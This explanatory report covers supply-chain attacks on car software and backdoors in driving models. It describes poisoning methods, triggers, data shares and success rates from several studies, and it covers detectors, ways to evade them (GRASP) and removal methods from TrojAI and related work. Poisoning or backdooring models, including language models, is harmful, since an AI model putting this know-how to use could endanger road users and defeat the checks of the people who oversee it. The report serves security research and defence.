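Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. But if they recompile the compiler with the version they already have, that version puts both changes into the new one. A compiler used to build a car's software could tamper with the braking code in the same way.

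A simpler attack of this kind happened in 2015, when programmers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tool for writing apps. The copies added malicious code to the apps built with them, and several of those apps reached Apple's App Store. The programmers could have avoided the attack by downloading Xcode from Apple, but downloading from the maker doesn't help if the maker's own compiler is compromised.

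Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered an answer that uses a second, unrelated compiler, T. The suspect compiler is A, its source code is s, and T(s) is the program that T produces from s.

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s).
2. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A has not been tampered with, both do exactly what s describes, so they should turn the same input into the same output. A was made by compiling s with A, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes and T does not, C will lack them and differ from A.

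T can be slow or old, as long as it compiles s correctly and does not contain the same attack. The compiler must also give the same output every time, or the files may differ even without tampering. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to check that code for harmful functions.

The test also requires the compiler's source code. Driving software often uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for running heavy calculations on graphics chips, according to Telematics Wire. Nvidia does not publish the complete source code of its CUDA compiler, so a carmaker cannot run Wheeler's test on it without Nvidia's help.

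### Component inventories

A carmaker may not know everything its suppliers have put in their software. A component inventory, or "software bill of materials", lists each library in a program and its version. Telematics Wire describes tools that find open-source components automatically and keep checking them against lists of known flaws, even after the car is on sale.

Such an inventory is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. On March 29, 2024, a company with a complete inventory could have searched it for XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and learned the same day which products to repair. The day before, the inventory would have shown a recent version from the official source with no known flaws.

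The list also has to include indirect dependencies. A list of only the libraries that OpenSSH's own developers use would have left out XZ Utils, because the distributions added the link to it when they modified OpenSSH.

### Signatures and secure boot

Code signing protects the finished program on its way to the car. The maker calculates a *hash* of the program, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even a single bit. The maker signs the hash with a private key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. Someone who intercepts and alters the update cannot produce a valid signature for it.

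*Secure boot* repeats such a check whenever the computer starts. A small, unchangeable program built into the chip checks the signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. This protects a car in a workshop or a car park. A signature check would also have blocked the altered software that Miller and Valasek installed on the Jeep's chip.

Both methods depend on the private key. The XZ attacker evidently had the project's signing key, so Liguori (2024), replying to Freund's announcement, distrusted even the older archives on the project's website. The Asus attackers' files also carried valid signatures. Secure boot checks programs only when they start, so an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in a genuine program while it is running.

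An attacker who has the hardware can also interfere with the signature check. In *fault injection*, the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply, or hits the chip with an electromagnetic pulse, just as it checks the signature. The processor may then skip the instruction that would have rejected the program. According to Breier and Hou, equipment for disturbing the power supply starts at tens of dollars. Fault injection has worked even on chips certified for ASIL D, whose paired processors check each other's results.

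Threat analyses can easily underrate this attack. Breier and Hou found that two of the standard's three example methods rate every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility, whether or not the chip is protected. The third, a points system, gives an electromagnetic attack on a boot or update check 27 points for the first person to work it out. The total drops to 11, which counts as high feasibility, for someone who repeats a published method on their own car.

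Breier and Hou propose treating the chip as unprotected until there is evidence that it can resist attack. If an attack could cause major or severe harm and would defeat secure boot, they require test results rather than a supplier's description. This seems reasonable, because a car may stay on the road for more than a decade after somebody publishes an attack on its chips. The harm may be limited to one car, unless the attacker also extracts a key that other cars share.

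### Uptane's separate keys

If a single key is enough to approve an update, anyone who steals that key can send software to the whole fleet. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, splits approval among several keys. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard.

The Uptane standard requires two repositories. The *Image repository* holds the approved programs and signed information about them. People control it and rarely update it, so the maker can keep its most important keys offline. The automated *Director repository* looks up which control units a car has and signs a list of the programs each one should install. The car's main update computer accepts a program only if the signed information from both repositories matches.

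An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore send a car only programs that the Image repository has already approved. An attacker who takes over the Image repository can add an altered planning program, but the Director will not send any car an instruction to install it. The standard assumes that an attacker may control either system but not both.

Each repository also divides its signing among four roles. The Root role lists the valid keys and can cancel a stolen one. Targets signs the hash and size of each program, Snapshot signs a record of which files belong together, and Timestamp shows whether anything new is available. A maker can require several signatures for one role, so that a dishonest employee cannot approve a program alone.

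An attacker who controls the Director might still send an old, genuine program with a known flaw, which is called a rollback attack. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) reported that researchers had criticized Uptane as open to such attacks. The current standard recommends, but does not require, a counter that lets a car refuse older versions.

Control units with little computing power are another weak point. *ASSURED* (2018) explains that Uptane lets them check only the Director's information. An attacker who had the Director's keys and controlled the car's main update computer could therefore install any program on them.

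Uptane protects the delivery of software, but its standard expressly does not cover malware in a trusted package or attacks on the build system. A planning program that contained the XZ backdoor, or one from a compromised build server like SolarWinds', would pass every Uptane check. An extension called Scudo partly fills this gap. It uses in-toto, a system in which each person or machine signs a record of the step it carried out, such as writing, testing or compiling the code. Before shipping a program, the maker can then check that it came from the code reviewers approved. SolarWinds adopted in-toto after it was attacked, according to Uptane's white paper on Scudo. DeLong and Sirish (2023) announced in *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* that members of the Uptane community had voted to accept Scudo.

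### When the maker approves the harmful code

A valid signature proves who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program is harmless. Likewise, the weights in a signed model file may be exactly as the developers left them even if an attacker poisoned the training data.

None of these countermeasures can stop a maker from adding a hidden feature itself. Its managers can have two programmers approve the change, then have the program built reproducibly, signed with the right keys and sent to every car through Uptane. Volkswagen's update with the steering-wheel check would have passed as genuine because it came from the maker.

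Reproducible builds can still help people who do not trust the maker, but only if the maker gives an independent assessor the source code and the build tools. The assessor can then confirm that the cars run the code under review, but must still read that code to find any hidden feature.

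## How can a trained driving model carry a backdoor?

In *BadNets*, a 2017 paper that became the standard early example of a backdoored network, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University trained a network to recognise American road signs and hid a backdoor in it. The network classified ordinary stop signs correctly, but classified those with a particular sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake when the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office.

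### How a few examples create a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the labels in the examples. If 100 of 10,000 training pictures show a stop sign with a sticker and carry the label "speed limit", a network that ignores the sticker gets those 100 wrong and can reach at most 99% accuracy on the training data. Only the sticker distinguishes these pictures from those of ordinary stop signs, so training strengthens the link between the sticker and the label "speed limit".

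A toy formula shows why ordinary accuracy hardly changes:

score for "stop" = 5 × octagon + 3 × red − 12 × sticker

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a positive score means "stop". An ordinary stop sign scores 8, and one with the sticker scores −4. In every picture without the sticker, the sticker's weight of −12 is multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the score.

The −12 is easy to spot here because each input has a name. A real network receives only the brightness and colour of each pixel and combines them through many layers, so no single weight stands for "sticker".

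An attacker can also take a finished model, train it a little further on altered examples and pass on the new file. The developer could then search its own training data and find nothing wrong.

Even the altered examples may have correct labels, so checking the labels may not reveal the tampering. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) added a dense cluster of lidar points to some of the cars in a training set and kept the label "car". The detector learned to treat the cluster as a sign of a car, and then often reported a car when the cluster appeared on a pedestrian or cyclist.

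### Stickers that fool an untampered model

A sticker can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker looks for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has, and needs no access to its training. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, point out that such patterns often stop working when the angle, distance or light changes. A backdoor is a hidden feature that the attacker adds by choosing a trigger and then training the model to respond to it, so the trigger can be an ordinary object.

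To tell whether the backdoor caused a failure, an experimenter has to show the same trigger to a clean model. If the clean model also fails, its failure is not due to the backdoor.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently put backdoors into nearly every stage of driving software. In perception, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* describes how a patch of mud or a traffic cone can shift the lane a camera model detects. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next moments of a scene from earlier ones. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues attacked the controllers that turn a plan into steering, throttle and braking.

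Other experiments target models that handle more of the driving task. Chen and colleagues trained a driving agent to swerve or brake when nearby cars moved in a set pattern. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveVLM, a model that receives images and written questions and replies in text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* describes VillainNet, an attack that hides a backdoor in one part of a much larger network.

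| Source | Target | Trigger | Attacker's access | Share altered | Reported result | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | One part of a "supernet" | Use of that part, for example in rain | Any stage of development | Not stated | 99% success | No vehicle test described |
| Chen and colleagues | Driving agent | Two nearby cars moving in a set pattern | Training data, including actions and rewards | 10% | 56–100% of drives failed | Simulator |
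| Wang and colleagues | DriveVLM | Graffiti plus a question in another language | Fine-tuning data | 10% | 90% success | Pictures with digitally added graffiti |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video world model | Oncoming delivery rider in yellow | Fine-tuning videos | 5% | 86.2% success | Recorded video |
| Parsons and Li | Lidar detector | Dense cluster of points | Recorded scenes, not labels | 0.5% (16 frames) | 73% reported as cars | Dataset |
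| *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Camera lane detection | Mud or a traffic cone | Training pictures | 1% or 10% | 64–68% or 74–77% success | Dataset; 62% on 50 real-world samples |
| Burbano and colleagues | Cruise and lane-keeping controllers | Rhythmic speed changes ahead; road patches | Driving data used for tuning | Part of the data | Up to 100% of runs crashed | Simulator and small robots |

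The percentages are not comparable because they measure different things, such as wrong labels, failed drives or simulated crashes. Some drives would also have failed without a backdoor. On the harder simulated roads, Chen and colleagues' agent failed about a fifth of its drives before anyone altered its training.

### What VillainNet's numbers mean

*SuperServe* (2023) explains that a supernet is one large network containing many smaller ones, called subnets, which share weights but differ in depth and width. A car could use a small subnet when it needs a fast answer and a larger one when accuracy matters more. VillainNet puts the backdoor into one subnet, and it stays inactive while the car uses the others.

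According to Georgia Tech, the attack succeeded 99% of the time once it was active, and checking a supernet for it would take 66 times as much computing power and time as an ordinary check. A supernet can have as many as 10 quintillion (10¹⁹) configurations. Checking them all would take far more than 66 times the work, so the search must cover only a small selection. If an ordinary check took one day, this one would take about two months on the same computers. The researchers call that infeasible, but a large carmaker could probably do it.

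The university's announcement also describes a hypothetical scenario in which hackers take control of a robotaxi and hold its passengers hostage. A wrong answer from one subnet would give hackers far less than control of a car. Only software that uses a supernet could have the flaw, although the announcement presents it as a danger to any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. The announcement doesn't name any carmaker that uses a supernet.

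### A rider who disappears from the forecast

Shuai and colleagues attacked VaViM, a world model that receives four frames of video and predicts the next four. In 5% of the training examples, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unaltered, with no rider. The model learned to predict that such a rider vanishes. A second model, VaVAM, uses the forecast to plan the car's path, and the researchers trained it only on unaltered driving data.

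When the rider was in all four frames, the world model left the rider out of its forecast in 92.5% of cases. In 86.2% of cases, the world model left the rider out and the planner drove on when it should have slowed or stopped. With a clean world model, the two figures were 18.8% and 12.5%, so the backdoor explains most but not all of these failures. Ordinary forecasts did not get worse by the researchers' measures.

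The backdoor sometimes activated without the exact trigger. A rider in blue led to the same double failure in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. A developer who tested the model with a variety of cyclists might therefore notice a problem without knowing the trigger.

It is unclear how many cases the researchers tested. An appendix lists 28 validation windows with the trigger for this version of the model, but none of the three main percentages matches a whole number of windows out of 28. The researchers also used recorded video, which continues unchanged whatever the planner decides, so the experiment cannot show whether the car would have braked a moment later.

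### A cruise controller with a dangerous rhythm

Low-level controllers are much simpler than neural networks. A PID controller, one of the two types that Burbano and colleagues attacked, can keep a car at a set distance from the one ahead. It compares the actual gap with the desired gap and calculates the acceleration, u, from the error, e:

u = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

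Engineers often use recorded driving data to choose the three numbers Kp, Ki and Kd. The attacker makes small changes to part of that data so that the tuning program picks numbers that work in normal traffic but amplify one rhythm of speeding up and slowing down. Well-timed pushes make a swing go higher for the same reason. An engineer can read all three numbers and see nothing odd, because the danger comes from how they interact with the car's motion.

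In the simulated attack, the attacker drove two places ahead of the backdoored car, with an innocent car in between. In one run at 72 kilometres per hour, the attacker slowed down, sped up after 5.5 seconds and slowed again at 11 seconds. The middle car followed these changes safely. The backdoored car reacted too late each time, and was speeding up to 100 kilometres per hour as the middle car slowed. It hit the middle car with a speed difference of about 19 kilometres per hour, and the attacker was not involved in the collision.

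The attack worked better when the attacker drove harder. At accelerations of up to 3 metres per second squared, 33% of runs with a PID controller ended in a crash, compared with 78% with an LQR controller, the other common type. At 3.5 to 5 metres per second squared, which is hard driving, every run ended in a crash. No car with a clean controller crashed. When the attack was repeated with small robots moving at 1 metre per second, the gentlest manoeuvre caused a collision half the time, and the two stronger ones always did.

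For lane keeping, patches on the road disturbed the car's estimate of its position. The backdoored PID car crossed the line by 62% of its own width. The clean car's result was 0%, but this follows from the set-up, because the researchers had set the disturbance so that a clean car would only just reach the line.

Acero, an existing test tool, searched for dangerous manoeuvres for more than 15 hours per controller and found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR. Acero always chooses the action that makes a collision more imminent at the next step, whereas this attack first has to make a collision less imminent for a while.

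Burbano and colleagues tested two defences, both of which work during tuning. The first, regularisation, penalises large values. It reduced the worst amplification in three of four cases, but the LQR cruise controller still had a peak of 14.3 decibels, or about fivefold. The second defence, for LQR controllers, assumes that someone may have changed any value in the data by up to ε. It looks for the best controller that satisfies this condition:

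worst amplification < γ, for every alteration no larger than ε

The researchers proved that a single mathematical condition covers all of the infinitely many possible alterations. They report no crashes in several simulations with this defence. The guarantee depends on a simplified model of the car and fails if the attacker made larger changes than the engineers allowed for. It also does not apply directly to a network with millions of weights.

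### Who could alter the data or the model

These attacks can take little computing time. For the lane-detection attack, making 177 altered pictures, or 1% of the training set, took about three minutes. Burbano and colleagues' program worked out its changes in less than ten seconds. Getting the altered material into a developer's training process is harder, and researchers disagree about who could do it.

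Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker is a dishonest annotation contractor. They point out that outside companies and crowd workers labelled well-known public driving datasets, including nuScenes and BDD100K. Parsons and Li consider it implausible that an attacker could alter labels, because crowd-sourced labels are reviewed and companies that label their own data control the process tightly. A contractor could plausibly mislabel stop signs, but Chen and colleagues' attack also requires changes to the recorded steering and to the rewards used in training, which someone hired to draw boxes around cars could not normally make.

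Parsons and Li imagine an attacker who needs no inside access and attaches an object to cars in public places, where data-collection vehicles record it. This attacker cannot choose which recordings the company keeps. The experiment also used a training set of only 3,260 frames, 16 of them altered. The same share of 10 million frames would be about 50,000, and the experiment does not show whether 16 would be enough in a set that large.

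Parsons and Li have not built the object either. They added its points to the lidar data digitally, starting from a sphere two metres across, and a real version would need reflectors on a frame. When they used a random cluster of the same size instead of their optimised one, the detector still classified 42% of the pedestrians and cyclists as cars, and missed the rest. Optimisation therefore helped, but extra points alone might confuse even a clean detector. When they altered 10% of the data for a second type of detector, the optimised cluster did worse than the random one unless they counted only confident detections.

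Tampering with a public base model may be an easier way to plant a backdoor. Shuai and colleagues note that developers often adapt world models from outside recordings, open models or other companies' pipelines. A backdoor in a popular open model could reach every developer that builds on it. A company that collects its own data and trains its own models from scratch avoids this danger, but still has to trust its employees.

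### Later training, other sensors and planning

A carmaker will usually train a model further after obtaining it, but this may not remove a backdoor. *BadNets* retrained its American network to recognise Swedish road signs, and the trigger still reduced the network's accuracy by 25% on average, so the backdoor partly survived. *BadDreamer* found that training the planner on clean data did not remove the backdoor, but the experiment kept the world model's weights fixed during that training. More training on clean data might weaken a backdoor that came with a base model. But if the altered examples are in the developer's own dataset, every new round of training on it can teach the model the backdoor again.

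Most of these attacks affect detection from only one sensor. Suppose a backdoored camera model misses 86% of yellow riders, a separate lidar detector misses 2%, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the failures are independent, both will miss the rider about 1.7% of the time. This protection may disappear if one network combines the sensors, because a backdoor in that network could make it ignore the lidar. Parsons and Li cite an earlier attack, BadFusion, in which a trigger in the camera image alone affected a detector that used both camera and lidar.

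A backdoor's effect also depends on how the planning software combines the many pictures a car receives as it approaches a junction. Suppose a stop-sign backdoor works on 62% of pictures, as the mud trigger did in the real-world lane test, and the car takes five independent pictures. If the car follows the majority, it will miss the sign on 72% of approaches. If one correct detection is enough to make it stop, it will miss the sign on only 9%. Successive pictures are usually similar, so in practice both figures would be closer to 62%.

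An attacker also has to keep the backdoor from acting by accident. Chen and colleagues' agent initially swerved at manoeuvres that merely resembled the trigger, and failed 78% to 100% of those drives. They cut the failures to 13% or less by adding as many examples of similar manoeuvres with the correct response as there were altered drives. But their most effective trigger was two cars passing at the same time, which happens on ordinary motorways, so test drivers would probably discover the backdoor. A rarer pattern, in which one car brakes suddenly while another overtakes, caused failures in only 56% of drives on the hardest roads.

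The DriveVLM backdoor is less likely to activate by accident because it needs both graffiti and a question in another language. This also makes it harder to use, since graffiti alone will not activate it if the car's software always asks its questions in English. Wang and colleagues report that the altered model did better than the original on most measures of ordinary performance. One of these, BLEU-1, counts words that match a reference answer, so it is a poor measure of safe driving.

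### Why there are no known cases on the road

None of these accounts describes a test in which a backdoored model drove a full-size car, and no confirmed backdoor in a production driving model appears to be public. The lack of public cases is some evidence that attackers are not often triggering backdoors in cars, but it cannot rule out backdoors that have not been triggered. A crash caused by a triggered backdoor might also look like an ordinary recognition error.

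Attackers may also have had little reason to plant a backdoor. Someone who wants one car to miss one stop sign can cover the sign without access to the car's software. A backdoor is worth the effort mainly for someone who can access a developer's data or models and wants to affect many cars at a chosen time.

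## Can a backdoor in a trained model be found or removed?

Researchers can find most of the backdoors they plant in small test models. Their detectors do worse on large or unfamiliar models, and no removal method can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors.

Many developers need these methods because somebody else trained their model. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) cites a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models, which they typically trained further for their own tasks. These developers have the model's weights but often not its original training data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA studied this situation in its TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. The programme's final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

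### Weight analysis

*Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights, without running the model on any pictures. A backdoor in a real network can shift the statistics of the weights as a whole, even though no single weight reveals it the way the sticker's −12 does in the toy formula.

A TrojAI team from the University of California San Diego developed one of the simplest checks. Suppose a trigger makes every sign look like a speed-limit sign. The network's last layer has a row of weights for each possible answer, and the "speed limit" row must respond to the trigger as well as to real speed-limit signs. Its weights therefore tend to add up to more than those in other rows. If five rows add up to 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3 and 7.8, a standard test for outliers divides the gap next to the odd value by the whole range:

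Q = (7.8 − 3.3) / (7.8 − 2.9) ≈ 0.92

With five values, chance alone rarely gives a result above 0.71, so the check would flag this model.

Other detectors collect many statistics from every layer, such as the largest and average weight, and feed them to a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. Checking a new model is then quick, but the classifier needs labelled models that resemble the suspect one, and a carmaker with a single large driving model may have none.

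### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* works backwards from an answer to the smallest change in the picture that forces it. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential method, takes each possible answer t in turn and looks for the patch that minimises this sum:

Σ L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × |m|

- x is a clean picture, and the sum Σ runs over a set of them.
- p is the pattern, meaning the colours of the patch.
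- m is the mask, a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it.
- f is the model, and L measures how far its output is from the answer t.
- |m| is the total of the mask, or roughly the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large one.

The computer adjusts m and p in small steps, much as training adjusts weights, but the model's own weights stay fixed. Suppose it finds these patches for a model that recognises seven signs:

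| Forced answer | Smallest patch that works (pixels) |
|---|---|
| Give way | 380 |
| Roundabout | 395 |
| Stop | 410 |
| School | 420 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 440 |
| No entry | 450 |
| Speed limit | 24 |

The median is 410 pixels, and the median distance from it is 30 pixels. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation and gives about 44. "Speed limit" is 386 pixels below the median, or nearly 9 of these units, while every other answer is within 1. A common threshold is 2, so the method would flag the model. It would also produce a picture of the suspected trigger.

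If the trigger affects only one kind of sign, as the sticker in *BadNets* did, the computer must try every pair of original and forced answers, which is 42 pairs for 7 kinds of sign and 9,900 for 100. In one TrojAI round, entrants had ten minutes to check each object-detection model, and several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a program from a team led by Purdue University, took a few hundred seconds because it dropped unpromising candidates early.

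Even after a correct search, engineers may not know what to look for on the road. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to recover triggers from an image model. 100 people then chose from eight options what each recovered picture showed, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. With one TrojAI team's entry, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture and 3% an apple.

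Trigger inversion also works best when the trigger is small and consistent, unlike a colour filter over the whole picture or a pattern of movement by nearby cars. Attackers can design backdoors to evade the search. For example, TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP, which changes how the model responds near the trigger so that a step-by-step search misses it.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

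Testers led by the US standards institute NIST prepared 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. For the early image rounds, they placed traffic signs on street scenes, added coloured shapes to some pictures as triggers, and changed the labels of those pictures. They also put triggers on signs that the backdoor was not meant to affect, but kept the correct labels, so that the model learned the exact combination of sign and trigger. They aimed for high accuracy in every model because a detector might otherwise mistake bad training for a backdoor.

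The testers published some models for practice, along with which ones had backdoors, and kept the rest on their own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, which ran without an internet connection, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand. The testers used a third set of models to check whether teams had tuned their programs to the test set through repeated attempts.

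The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The table gives the best AUC of each weight-analysis method that Reese and colleagues report for the round.

| Models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion or a related method |
|---|---|---|
| Street-sign recognition, 2022 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
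| Object detection, 2022 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agent crossing a simple grid, 2023 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent crossing a randomised grid, 2023 | 0.89 to 0.95 | 1.00 |

The agents had learned through rewards (reinforcement learning) to cross a grid without entering squares of lava. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent headed for the lava. The method in the last column measured how each part of the agent's view affected its decisions, without reconstructing the trigger. By this measure, a backdoored agent did not treat lava as something to avoid.

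An AUC of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of verdicts are right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and that 1% of models have a backdoor. Only about 8% of the flagged models would really have one:

(0.9 × 1%) / (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99%) ≈ 8%

A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. If the model passes, the probability of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.11%. Hundreds of millions of test miles would leave that probability at 1% if the attacker withheld the trigger during testing. A pass is much stronger evidence against a backdoor than a clean driving record is, provided that the detector works as well on the carmaker's model as it did on the test models.

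### Why scores fell on larger and unfamiliar models

TrojAI gives two reasons to doubt that. With the same data and type of trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A large network has spare weights, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes, which are harder to detect than the bigger changes needed in a small network. Larger models also produce more statistics, and a classifier needs more examples to learn from them. The comparison is rough because backdoors are harder to detect in some network designs than in others. Driving is a demanding task, which may leave a network less room for a backdoor, but driving models are far larger than most of those in the table.

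Detectors also depended on the kind of model they were trained on. The 2022 object-detection round used one dataset and two network designs, and weight analysis did well. The 2023 round mixed several datasets and designs, and scores for the same approach fell to between 0.56 and 0.75. Among the early image detectors, one team's entry did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round, so the problem can shrink with practice.

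How well a backdoor detection method works can depend on how the models' training started. One weight-analysis method worked well on models trained from the same starting model, because their weights lined up. On German traffic-sign models that started from random weights, it scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.90.

Making a backdoor work only some of the time did little to hide it in TrojAI's question-answering models, where the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05. In a small test on large language models, detectors that had scored perfectly on strong backdoors gave much more variable results on weaker ones.

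### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For any test that runs in a reasonable time,

| Pr(test accepts the honest model) − Pr(test accepts the backdoored model) | ≤ ε

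where ε is so small that nobody could use the difference in practice.

Their first result shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to any model without it being found by testers who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, of the kind that protects software updates. If certain details of the input form a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it answers normally. The attacker, who holds the private key, can give an input a valid signature by changing it slightly. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof therefore assumes, as online banking does, that forging signatures is infeasible.

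A tester who can read the model's code might notice the signature check. The second result holds even for testers who can see everything, including the weights and training data, but only for certain simple models. In these models, the developer fills the first part of the network with random numbers and never trains it. A dishonest developer can hide a backdoor by drawing the numbers from a slightly different distribution, while still using the agreed data and training method. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from properly drawn ones.

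The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions, but this is easy to read too broadly. The second result does not cover the deep networks that carmakers train from end to end. Both results assume an attacker who trains or supplies the model, not a contractor who slips altered pictures into a dataset. They show that some backdoors are undetectable, but TrojAI's detectors found many ordinary ones. The signature trigger would also be hard to use on a road, because camera noise would probably spoil a signature printed on a sticker. An attacker who could alter the digital image inside the car would avoid this problem.

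### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

The theorem rules out detecting a backdoor but does not rule out removing it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. The methods don't need access to the model's weights, but they rely on a mathematical pattern in the correct answers.

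A toy example shows the idea. Suppose the correct answers follow a rule f in which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and that adding a random r to any x gives an input that is itself completely random. To find f(x), the user never shows the model x. She picks a random r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Each question on its own is a random input, so a trigger in x does not reach the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time, even when x contains the trigger. Repeating the subtraction with three different values of r and taking a majority vote reduces the error to about 0.1%.

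This works only if the correct answers follow such a rule. A picture of a stop sign with random pixels added has no useful answer, and nobody knows of a suitable rule for street scenes. Carmakers can't use the result for now, but it is a reason to keep looking for removal methods.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The usual way to remove a backdoor is *fine-tuning*, or further training on clean examples. This fails in the toy formula because training changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the sticker's input is 0 in every clean picture, so its weight stays at −12. In a real network, the backdoor shares weights with ordinary recognition, so clean training alters the backdoor but doesn't always remove it.

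If trigger inversion has recovered the trigger, developers can weaken the backdoor more effectively by retraining the model on pictures that contain the trigger but have the correct labels. In TrojAI's tests on language models, this kind of retraining cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* describes fine-tuning as generally more effective than *pruning*, which deletes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. But fine-tuning works much less well when clean data are scarce. It also often stops the model from giving the attacker's answer without restoring the right one. A repaired model might no longer classify the stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign, but could still fail to classify it as a stop sign.

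Developers can combine pruning and fine-tuning by deleting neurons that are barely active on clean pictures and then fine-tuning the rest. *BadPatches* (2025) tested this on image models in which different groups of neurons handle different parts of a picture. The combination cut one backdoor's success rate to 3.8%, but another, which exploited the way the model assigns parts of a picture to those groups, still succeeded 31.4% of the time. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy on clean pictures to as low as 73.8% before fine-tuning. A pedestrian detector that lost that much accuracy would be more dangerous than most backdoors, so the developer would have to repeat the detector's safety tests after the repair.

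### TrojAI's removal results

TrojAI added removal to its goals in 2022 and scored it by *fidelity*, which penalises both a surviving backdoor and lost accuracy:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of accuracy kept)

Fidelity is the share of attack success a repair removes multiplied by the share of accuracy it keeps. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Simple pruning scored 0.52 on image models and left attack success at 24%. It also reduced the accuracy of models that never had a backdoor to 51%, so a carmaker that pruned every model as a precaution would ruin the clean ones.

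The best image method in the report, from the research institute SRI International, compares the network's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, then corrects the network's answer. The method was trained on 288 street-sign models, half of them backdoored. It reduced attack success to 7%, with 96% accuracy on the backdoored models. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table. In a separate test, attack success rose from 18% to 29% when the reference pictures came from a different setting. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor remains and the correction has to run on every picture.

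Language models proved harder. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the organisers' sample program. This difficulty matters for driving models that reply in text, such as DriveVLM.

Backdoor removal remains unsolved partly because nobody can confirm that it has worked. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure how often the attack still succeeds, and one who recovers a trigger cannot tell whether the model contains another. TrojAI put as many as four triggers in a single model. The program's final report warns that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

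### Defences during training

A developer who controls the training can act earlier, by *screening* the data. In the earlier example, 100 stop signs with stickers are labelled "speed limit". They are the only octagons with that label, so software that groups similar pictures would probably separate them, and a person could then inspect them. Screening needs few resources compared with training, but it is much less effective when the labels are correct, as they were in the lidar attack that added points to cars. Reese and colleagues also cite work on language models in which altering 0.5% of the training data caused harmful behaviour despite simple screening for anomalies.

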